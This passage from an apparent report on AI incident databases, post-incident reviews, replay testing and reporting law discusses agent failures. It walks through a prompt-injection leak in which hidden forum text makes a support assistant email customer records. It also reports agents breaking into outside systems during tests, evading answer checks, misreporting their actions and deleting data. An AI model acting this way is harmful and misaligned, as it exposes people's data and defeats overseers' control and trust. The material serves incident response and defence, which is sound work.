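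The Agent Incident Registry, from September 2026, is much closer to what a security team needs. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, companies' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to produce 487 records. They required each record to have a retrievable public source and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event, and excluded 52 leads that lacked this support.

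One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked every record with those labels visible. This check could catch mistakes but could not measure how often two people would independently agree. The registry excludes deepfakes, biased outputs and most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Responders can search by the part of the system involved, how the failure started, how independently the agent acted and whether anyone suffered harm. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. They plan to set up an independent corrections process, but it was not yet running when they completed the dataset.

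MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods. It follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques, and includes methods such as poisoning a model or giving it inputs designed to mislead it. Its case studies connect these techniques to particular attacks. A responder who recognises one step can look up what an attacker might do next, as the manufacturer's team could after the ransomware attack. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS suitable for threat intelligence feeds. It offers less help with a control incident, which has no attacker. (MITRE also has a restricted scheme for sharing incidents, separate from this public catalogue.)

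The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses that contributors submit. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, which someone had already pointed out on Twitter in March 2022. AVID covers the development of AI systems, not their operation, so it would be of little use to the retailer during a leak.

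| Collection | What enters | Who checks or labels it | What a responder can search by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms in public reports | Human editors | Text, system, deployer and harmed party; harm or cause where annotators have added them |
| OECD AIM | Incidents and hazards in the news | Largely automated | Harm, severity, people affected and place |
| AIAAIC | Public incidents and controversies | Human curators | Sector, country, operator, purpose and issue |
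| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AIID's incidents | A language model | Cause, type of risk, severity and EU risk level |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent-related events and demonstrated weaknesses with a quotable source | A curator and a second reviewer | Part of the system, trigger, autonomy and outcome |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI, with case studies | MITRE | Attackers' tactics and techniques |
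| AVID | Weaknesses that contributors submit | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which runs it | Type of risk and stage of development |

### How many records concern security

The available figures suggest that roughly a tenth of AIID's incidents concern the security of an AI system. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) sorted 319 AIID incidents involving AI companies into MIT's risk categories. The categories that cover model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, accounted for less than 10%. Security attacks and weaknesses together with models' lack of capability or robustness accounted for 29%, but this figure includes many ordinary failures. Security incidents make up a similar share, 9%, of RiskNet, which also draws on news reports. If a tenth is about right, AIID had around 140 security incidents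 in March 2026.

This estimate probably omits most control incidents, such as an agent breaking into a company without being instructed to. These would probably fall under MIT's separate category for failures and limitations of AI systems, which made up 25% of Piao and colleagues' sample. Most of that category is unlikely to concern security, but a responder cannot identify the break-ins by category alone.

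Security incidents can also be hard to recognize from their titles. McGregor's example of a security incident is Incident 6, in which users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist and anti-Semitic messages. The title mentions only the offensive posts, so a responder searching for attacks on a system that learns from its users could easily overlook the incident.

The Agent Incident Registry is far more relevant, though it contains fewer actual incidents than its size suggests. Of its 487 records, 285 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 44 concern physical machines that do not use generative AI. Kumar and colleagues keep demonstrations separate from real harm, so a responder can filter them out, but they are worth including when an attack is new. For example, the crafted email that made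 Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data is in the registry only as a demonstration, yet it would be one of the best precedents for the retailer.

### How many records state a technical cause

When Paeth and colleagues reviewed AIID, about a quarter of its incidents (188 of more than 750) had labels from Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), the taxonomy that covers technical causes. The share with an established cause is probably lower, because annotators can mark a cause as "potential". Some incidents, such as a deepfake made with software that worked as intended, have no technical failure to explain.

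Turri and Dzombak found a similar weakness in 2022. The databases they compared tended to record an incident's location and sector, but too little about its causes, effects or the response. They argue that describing an incident only by its observable features can oversimplify it. Investigators may need the system's inputs and outputs, its training data and a history of when its developers retrained it to find the underlying factors, but reporters seldom have access to any of these.

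Kumar and colleagues do better by concentrating on agents and using technical sources. They identify a specific way the failure began, such as an injected instruction or a malicious component, in 374 of their 487 records (77%). These categories are still broad. For instance, "Autonomous action without an adversary" rules out an attacker but does not explain why the agent acted.

Other parts of the registry are much emptier. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked or failed. The tool access field is "unknown" in all 487, and adding a field does not help if the sources lack the information. This is a serious gap, because the most useful fact for other companies about the retailer's leak was what the assistant could access.

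### Disclosure policies compared with recorded incidents

Companies also learn about weaknesses from outside researchers. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what researchers may report and how, and a bug bounty pays them for valid reports. Piao and colleagues examined whether these policies match the incidents that AI companies have. They selected 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and found 168 policies. They linked 320 AIID incidents, up to December 2024, to 47 of the companies.

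Of the companies studied, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those that did were most willing to accept reports of familiar security problems. All the policies that addressed unauthorised access to data through AI accepted reports of it. Ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, but only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks. Some companies said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, or that they could not fully fix it.

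The policies matched the recorded incidents poorly. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. OpenAI accounted for 26% of the company mentions in misinformation cases, yet it excluded such problems because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Conversely, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which were rare in AIID.

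Companies were also slow to update their policies. The earliest incidents in the sample date from about 2012, but the first company to mention AI in its policy was Tripadvisor, which in 2018 told researchers not to report attacks on its AI systems. Of the AI-related policy changes that Piao and colleagues found, 70% came in 2023 and 2024.

Companies are not necessarily preparing for the wrong problems. Misinformation is meant to attract attention, so reporters find it easily, whereas a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never notice that someone exploited it. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say their comparison with incidents is less precise than the rest of their study. A policy that doesn't mention AI may also cover it in practice. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, even though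 its policy didn't mention AI.

The mismatch shows that the two channels collect different information. Researchers report technical weaknesses to the company concerned, while AIID's editors mostly see what reaches the press. The retailer would therefore need to search AIID and also ask its model's developer about known attacks, though a developer without a reporting channel may have little to share.

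### What the collections miss

AIID, AIM and AIAAIC usually include an event only after a journalist has heard about it. Few security incidents are visible from outside a company, unlike a self-driving car running a red light, which a passer-by can film. If a retailer's AI assistant exports customer records, for example, nobody outside the company can see it happen, and customers who then receive fraudulent calls have no reason to suspect an AI system.

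Language affects coverage too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes searching news sites and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. These searches help fill a gap, but they also create clusters, such as a large group of reports from Kosovo in his next batch, which a reader could mistake for a sudden rise in AI failures there. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on AIID's English summaries for some events elsewhere, so their registry has some of the same gaps as AIID.

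Well-known companies and prolific researchers are also more visible. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions in Piao and colleagues' incidents, which probably reflects its fame and its many users as well as any faults in its products. In the Agent Incident Registry, one independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main sample, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

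All of these collections contain little first-hand evidence. Few have anything like the transcripts that METR read after the Hugging Face incident, and judging by Manifold's ledger, companies seldom publish full details of an agent's setup. Turri and Dzombak contrast this scarcity with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which had received more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers. They argue that developers and users might also report AI incidents if doing so didn't harm their reputations.

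### Why the counts are not rates

AIID added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36%. This does not show that AI failures became more common. Atherton explains that some of the new records came from working through older reports or systematically collecting one type of incident. An incident can be added to the database long after it happens.

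Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID's editors continue to add incidents to past years, so annual totals can change after they are charted. Totals for recent years are likely to be too low at first, which can make a rising trend appear to level off.

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems are running or how often people use them. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road, so the total number of crashes can still rise. For agents, the equivalent of miles driven might be the number of tasks or tool calls, but companies rarely publish either. McGregor describes a framework that tracks changes in harm and in use separately, and thinks researchers can apply it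 on a large scale. But he calls a separate project, which uses public health methods to estimate current trends in incidents, possible but "super hard".

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids some of this difficulty by measuring media coverage. It sorts AIM's material into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that coverage is growing for some and intermittent or declining for others. This is a reasonable use of the data as long as readers remember that fewer articles about cyberattacks, for example, could mean either fewer attacks or less interest from newspapers.

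Incident collections in other fields have the same limits. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs the aviation reporting system, says its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs or establish a stable trend. They also say their own registry should not be used to rank companies or estimate the risk of deploying an agent.

### What a responder can still gain

An incident responder usually needs a similar case more than a failure rate. One well-sourced record can show that a failure is possible and suggest where to look for its cause, even if nobody knows how common the failure is. Public accounts have gaps, but they can contain enough detail to support useful experiments, such as Wang and colleagues' reconstructions of agent incidents.

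Relying on the press also has an advantage, because AIID's editors do not need a company's permission to record an incident. Google confirmed its break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them, so a database that uses news reports could have included the case before one that relies on companies' own submissions.

Responders can search AIID's full text, filter the results and download the whole database. Its Risk Checklists feature retrieves incidents by a system's purpose, technology and possible failures. This feature is probably more useful before a company deploys a system than during an emergency, when the company may not yet know what failed.

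If the retailer had to search these collections during its leak, it would do best to start with the Agent Incident Registry, where it could search for enterprise assistants and indirect prompt injection together. It could then use ATLAS to find out what else the attacker might try. Because the retailer's first explanation might be wrong, it would be worth searching the text of AIID next for cases with a similar result but a different cause.

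The registry can also reveal gaps in how companies test their agents. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of how agents respond to hidden instructions from an attacker. The registry has 12 categories for the part of a system involved in a failure, and InjecAgent covers only three of them. In 92 of the registry's records, no attacker triggered the failure. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would not learn whether its agent might delete a live database during ordinary work.

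## Turning one incident into a lesson others can use

Public collections of AI incidents rarely record what an agent could access, which safeguards worked or why the failure happened. Usually only the affected organisation and its suppliers can provide these facts, which they establish in a post-incident review. The review covers what happened, why, how the response went and what will change. CoSAI recommends holding it within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, with every team involved, and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of people to blame. Engineers who expect punishment have a reason not to report mistakes such as giving an assistant too much access.

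### The post-incident review

Suppose the furniture retailer reviews its leak, in which hidden text on a repair forum led its support assistant to email 300 customers' records to an attacker. The team first builds a timeline, using the session identifier to join entries from the web gateway, the order database and the mail server. The timeline should include the day someone gave the assistant permission to email anyone, which falls outside the period from detection to resolution that CoSAI suggests documenting. It should also show when staff learned of each event. If customers complained nine days after the export, those nine days are a measure of the retailer's monitoring, and its response time runs from the complaint until it removed the mail permission.

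The team then gathers records of what the model saw and did. In SC Media, AIUC's founders recommend saving any outside pages an agent read, since these can change or disappear, and recording how people and security systems responded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The model's developer may hold some of this, so the retailer should ask for it early and note anything it does not receive. CoSAI adds that developers may train future models on users' inputs, so the retailer needs to find out whether the 300 customers' details could end up in training data.

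Next, the team separates the trigger from the root cause and the contributing conditions. The trigger was the hidden text. The root cause was the assistant's ability to open any order and email anyone, without which the text could not have caused the leak. Contributing conditions, such as the lack of an alert for bulk lookups, made the damage worse or harder to notice. A team that mistakes the trigger for the root cause will block the forum but leave the assistant open to the same attack from another page. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends looking beyond the technical failure to the choices behind the deployment. At the retailer, that would mean asking who decided that a support assistant needed access to every order.

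Reviewers can reasonably disagree about the root cause. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues choose the one closest to the agent's decision. By that rule, the root cause might be that the assistant followed instructions on a web page, so the retailer should record both explanations.

An incident report should also test the causes it proposes. Wang and colleagues define a cause's effect as the probability of harm with the hazard present minus the probability with it removed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a single step. It resets the environment to the moment before the blamed action, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent continue alone several times to see how often it completes the task correctly. Changing one step is often not enough. When Wang and colleagues changed only the first harmful step, the harm disappeared in 118 of 208 sessions that had ended badly.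 *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that a failure can recur even when a replay has not preserved the original context. Its replays stop as soon as a request differs from the recording.

The review should record which safeguards failed and which held. For example, if the assistant had no access to payment details, that limit kept the leak from becoming much worse. Kumar and colleagues note that organisations seldom report controls that hold, so outsiders learn mostly about the ones that fail. AIUC's founders would also ask whether earlier tests had flagged the behaviour, and how the team responded to any warning.

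Finally, each change needs an owner and a deadline. Nelson and colleagues list four ways to respond to a risk, and the retailer could use all of them:

- It can mitigate the risk by restricting whom the assistant may email.
- It can avoid part of the risk by removing web search.
- It can transfer some of the cost to an insurer.
- It can accept whatever remains.

A few months later, someone other than the owner of the changes should test them by trying to make the assistant email an outside address. A closed ticket doesn't prove that the changes work, and Capital One had accepted controls on paper that it did not enforce.

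### A model record

Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. The illustrative record below shows what the retailer could publish and how someone at another company could use each field.

| Field | The retailer's entry | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, exact version and settings of the rented model on the day | Check whether they use the same model, and test it |
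| Instructions | Help customers; search the web if the manuals have no answer; nothing about instructions found in web pages | Look for the same omission in their own prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Search the web, open any order, start returns, email anyone, save pages and notes; no human approval | Look for the same combination in their own systems |
| Input | A question about a wobbly table; a forum page with white text on white asking for recent orders | Build a harmless test page; search saved documents for hidden text |
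| Action | Looked up 300 orders, emailed them to an outside address, answered the question correctly, saved the page | Search their logs for bulk lookups followed by an outside email |
| Detection | Customers' complaints after nine days; no alert | Add an alert; keep logs for well over nine days |
| Containment | Withdrew email and bulk lookup; switched off web search; kept answers from the manuals | Prepare and rehearse the same steps |
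| Cause | Trigger: hidden text. Root cause: access to all orders and any email address. Condition: no alert for bulk lookups | Decide whether their system shares the root cause or only the trigger |
| Fix | Email and orders limited to the current customer; saved page deleted; index rebuilt | Apply the same limits and try to break them |
| Residual risk | Hidden text could still distort advice or start an unwanted return; head of support accepts this for six months | Decide whether they could accept the same risk |

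The field for tools and permissions is probably the most widely useful, because a bank with a different model could still recognise the tools and permissions of its own mail assistant. The judgement about residual risk is harder to transfer, because bad advice about a table is a nuisance, but a pharmacy could not accept the same risk with advice about medicines.

The retailer should mark each entry as confirmed, suspected or unknown, since public accounts of incidents often contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, date or model name. Two others conflicted with their sources. One had a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

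A good description can let someone else reproduce a failure. Wang and colleagues had some of their replications rebuilt blind, and harm occurred in 11 of 30 sessions, compared with 11 of 33 in the original study. The samples are small, but the similar rates suggest that the result did not depend on one particular reconstruction.

### From the record to a repeatable test

The retailer can turn its record into a test to rerun after every change. Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor test because the model may respond differently and the forum page may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records each point where a rerun could diverge, such as a call to the model or to another tool. Developers then choose which points return their recorded results and which run again with new code.

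For the retailer, the recording would supply the forum page and the model's request to email the orders. The new permission check would run live, with a dummy mail server so that no real email could go out. The test would pass if the check blocked the email. Because the test doesn't call the model, it takes little compute, and the retailer can run it whenever a programmer edits the assistant's code.

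Chawla and Koul turned six recorded failures into tests, including an email sent to too broad an audience and the deletion of a live file. In all six cases, the tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. The researchers then made 192 small alterations to the repairs, and the tests caught 51. None of the 141 missed alterations let the recorded unsafe action through, but the tests could not have caught 110 of them because they made no difference on the recorded input. Each recording covers only one input. For example, if the retailer had only capped the number of orders per conversation at 200, a replay of the 300-order export would pass, even though someone could still export 200 orders.

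The evidence is also limited because Chawla and Koul wrote the six incidents, the repairs and the tests themselves, and used simulated model outputs. Such a replay checks the code around the model but cannot show how the model would react to a differently worded instruction. To test that, the retailer has to run the live assistant on a test page many times. It also needs a copy of the page without the hidden text as a control, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If the assistant also exports orders after reading the clean page, the hidden text does not fully explain the failure.

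### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the repaired assistant still fails with probability p each time it reads the test page. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, a single run misses the failure 98% of the time, and ten runs reveal it only about 18% of the time. The retailer needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

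| Failure rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The failure in the Replit reconstruction occurred about half the time, and a few runs are enough to find a failure that frequent. They are much less useful for checking a repair, because they can easily miss a failure that has become rare but still happens.

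The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a series of clean runs. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the failure rate at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. This is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. After 149 clean runs, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2%. After one clean run, the exact bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, the Wilson interval, which gives upper bounds of about 20% after 15 clean runs and 11% after 30.

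These calculations assume that every run has the same probability of failure and that no run affects another. If the assistant keeps notes from earlier tests in its memory, the runs are not independent. If the software reuses a stored answer, 149 runs may amount to one run copied 149 times. The probability also changes if the developer updates the model halfway through. The retailer should therefore reset the assistant before each run, record the model version and decide the number of runs in advance. The bound no longer holds if the retailer repeats a failed series until one has no failures.

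The test must also detect every failure. Wang and colleagues use code that inspects the final state of the environment, because agents sometimes misreport their actions. The retailer should likewise check the dummy mail server instead of asking the assistant whether it sent anything.

Even when these assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works, so a low failure rate on one page may not predict the rate on the next. Even at a 2% failure rate, an assistant that read such pages 1,000 times a year would leak data about 20 times. These are strong reasons to enforce limits in code. A permission check that works the same way every time needs only one test for each relevant case, while the model's judgement needs hundreds.

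### Responses in 9,705 news articles

The retailer may also want to know what other organisations did after their incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract any responses the articles explicitly described, and it found at least one response in each of about 6,900 articles.

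The model then sorted the responses, in batches of 2,000 incidents, into draft categories. The researchers compared these by hand with MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which groups 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. They added nine subcategories, seven of them in four new categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
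- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility

The other two new subcategories are incident investigation, and training and support for the people affected. GPT-5-mini assigned up to five of the resulting 32 labels to each text, making 23,994 assignments in total. The researchers checked 300 texts by hand and revised the instructions until they were satisfied with the results.

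Popchanovska and colleagues describe the result as a 67% expansion of the taxonomy, but this figure is the ratio of the 9,629 uses of new labels to the 14,365 uses of old ones. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, and new labels make up 40% of all label uses. The finding is still useful because it shows that a taxonomy built from published advice had omitted much of what organisations do after a failure.

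Despite its title, the study does not show what works. It never compares how often failures recurred after different responses, and it counts denial as a mitigation even though denial repairs nothing. It also takes companies' statements from the press. The responses it extracted to disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, for example, include YouTube's claim that it acts quickly on inappropriate content it discovers. Because the study counts articles rather than incidents, a widely covered incident can count several times. The researchers judged accuracy by their own agreement on each label and give no error rate. The retailer could use the categories as a checklist, perhaps as a reminder that its customers may need compensation, but they would not help it choose between two technical repairs.

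### Obstacles to sharing

Details that help defenders can also help attackers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety and security, recommends sharing cleaned-up traces of what the agent did, withholding text that others could use in an attack, and releasing details in stages. The retailer could warn others on the first day that web pages can make a support assistant export orders. Once it restricts the assistant's permissions, it could publish the rest of its record without the attacker's exact words.

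Without the exact text of the hidden instruction, another company would have to write its own to test its assistant, which might resist that version but obey the original. Developers of filters would also want the original text. It would be reasonable to give it to them privately rather than publish it, since most companies can limit an assistant's permissions without seeing it.

Legal privilege is harder to work around. National Law Review suggests having lawyers direct the investigation, but sharing the analysis with outsiders may still weaken the privilege. The retailer could ask its lawyers to approve a separate factual record that leaves out their advice, though the facts might still help a customer who sues. AIUC's founders recommend anonymous reports, but these would protect the retailer less if newspapers had already covered the fraudulent calls, because readers could easily guess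 which company it was.

Personal data is mostly a technical problem. The raw trace contains the names, addresses and phone numbers of 300 people, but a test needs only records of the same form. Chawla and Koul's tool removes sensitive values before it stores a recording and keeps the structure the test depends on. The retailer could replace its customers' details with invented ones and check that the test gives the same result. It should also remove personal details from free text, such as a customer's question that mentions an illness.

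Some lessons stop applying when the model changes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes checking this by giving a new model the tool results from a recorded case and comparing its observations, inferences and conclusion with the old model's. This avoids touching live systems, but if the new model requests something the old one never did, the recording contains no result for that request. Wang and colleagues instead rerun their offline replications, which costs between $0.54 and $47 for each new model. They count a failure that appears only in the newer model as a regression.

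A finding that one model ignores white text could become outdated within months, so the retailer's record needs the date of its last test as well as the date of the incident. The lesson about permissions should last much longer, because an assistant that cannot email strangers is safer whichever model it uses.

### Evidence that lessons prevent repeats

Very little direct evidence shows that recording lessons makes AI failures less likely to recur. Kumar and colleagues built their registry partly to prevent repeated failures, but say it cannot show whether controls work. A proper test would follow organisations that received the lessons and compare them with similar ones that did not.

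The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which current models still repeated many of the reported mistakes. Publishing an incident therefore does not by itself make later models safe. Warnings that named a hazard and its consequence helped much more, reducing harm in all five models. Restating a rule, or giving the fact without the consequence, left most of the harm in place.

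Wang and colleagues also tested defences described in the incident reports. None of the five models caused harm when the user had to confirm actions, or when software tracked where data came from and where it was going. Checks for particular wording were weaker, because rephrased attacks still caused some of the harm. This supports the retailer's decision to publish its permission limits instead of a list of forbidden phrases.

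In these experiments, the researchers already knew which lesson applied. But a company has to find the right record, recognise that it applies to its own system, and make the change before the failure happens. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure only after its own models had broken into three organisations, and OpenAI's June warning had not reached the leaders who handled the compromised service in July.

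## Mandatory reports, confidential exchange and independent investigation

A company that wants to avoid repeating another firm's AI failure usually needs facts that never reach the press, such as what the agent could access and when staff first noticed a problem. A law can require the organisations that hold these facts to report incidents, companies can exchange information in confidence, or an outside body can investigate. None of these methods yet works well for the typical laboratory incident of 2026, in which agents under test broke into someone else's systems.

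### What companies must report

The table compares the main reporting rules in the EU and the US. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a general US cybersecurity law.

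| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports |
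| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | 5 days for a breach; otherwise as above | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
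| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident; a ransomware payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | CISA | Anonymised quarterly summaries |

California's "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event, which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the law:

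- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception.

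New York's lawmakers originally tied reports to much larger disasters, with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's definition in the final amendments.

Some of these duties do not apply yet. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably cover little until then.

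CIRCIA's reporting duties are not in force either. In April 2024, CISA proposed the detailed rule, which will determine which organisations have to report. Companies objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other duties. MeriTalk (2026) reports that CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still under review as of 11 November.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so they don't limit how long the company can take to discover it. Even with its 84-day delay over the Medicare portal, OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table if it discovered the break-in late enough.

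### Control incidents that harm nobody outside

The takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which staff discovered on 5 July 2026, harmed nobody outside the company. A report on it could have helped other laboratories, but probably none of these laws required one.

Article 73 of the AI Act would not cover the takeover. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. The Act also exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The code of practice is broader, because a developer could treat the takeover as a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the research exemption might still apply to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

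In California, loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI would have had to consider the deception category instead. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply. But taking over a server is not necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI would also have had to judge whether the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even the break-in at Hugging Face is a doubtful case. METR found that the agents were partly trying to get round a check on how they had obtained their answers. A lawyer could call that either deceiving the developer or a clumsy attempt to pass a test, and the same doubt will arise under the RAISE Act.

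CIRCIA places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the cyber incident. Hugging Face might have to report a break-in like July's, and a laboratory might have to report the takeover of its own service, if the final rule covers them and the incident is substantial. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. This designation could bring more AI companies under CIRCIA, depending on how CISA has written the rule.

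Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system offered to third parties. The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it, because the July break-in began in a test and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

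The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would require incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own incident-reporting duties. Broadband Breakfast reports that one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws but has not published the text.

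Lawmakers have a good reason to exempt tests from mandatory reporting: developers try to make models misbehave every day, and a report every time they succeed would overwhelm the authorities. But the exemption should end when the agent leaves the test. The US agencies' definition of a control incident is roughly right, because it depends on whether the agent broke the operator's limits and applies during training and evaluation, but it appears only in voluntary guidance.

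### What a report contains

Reports must also contain the right facts. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's draft template with proposals from the OECD and CSET. The Commission asks for three dates: when the incident began, when it ended and when the company detected it. A regulator can use these dates to distinguish a company that monitored its system poorly from one that detected the incident but kept quiet. But the template does not define the "end", so one company might give the date of the repair and another the date when the harm stopped.

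The Commission's reporting format identifies a system by details such as its serial number and software version, and the only affected parties it covers are users. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke in, so a report in this format could easily leave out the victim. The OECD's format suits agents better because it records how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted and whether businesses were harmed.

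Every company will also find it hard to explain an incident's cause within a few days, so the Commission sensibly asks for a likely cause first and the root cause in a final report.

A report helps other responders only if the recipient shares information from it. Under CIRCIA, CISA must identify signs of an attack that others can look for, and must distribute defensive measures. SC Media's commentary *One report, many missions* argues that this matters more than collecting reports, because a campaign may become visible only when someone combines information from several victims. The break-ins during Irregular's tests show how this could work with AI. An authority with reports from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google would have seen that all four involved the same testing company, and could have asked that company's other clients to check their records. It could not have done this before late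 July, because none of the laboratories had noticed the break-ins until then.

### Confidential exchange

Companies can also tell one another about problems before the law requires a report, and in more detail than they would publish.

| Scheme | Who can take part | What they share | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop the most capable models and join | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Other members |
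| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that submit incidents and that MITRE accepts | Anonymised incident data | Other participants |
| Reports to CAISSI and the NSA | Organisations that train or test agents | Control incidents and near misses | The two agencies |
| Voluntary reports to CISA | Any organisation | Cyber incidents | CISA, which can warn likely targets |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, critical infrastructure operators and others | Software vulnerabilities that AI has found | Software makers, system operators and federal agencies |

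The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its presentation at the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, while a company sends an incident report to an authority after the event. The Forum only shares information and takes no part in mandatory reporting.

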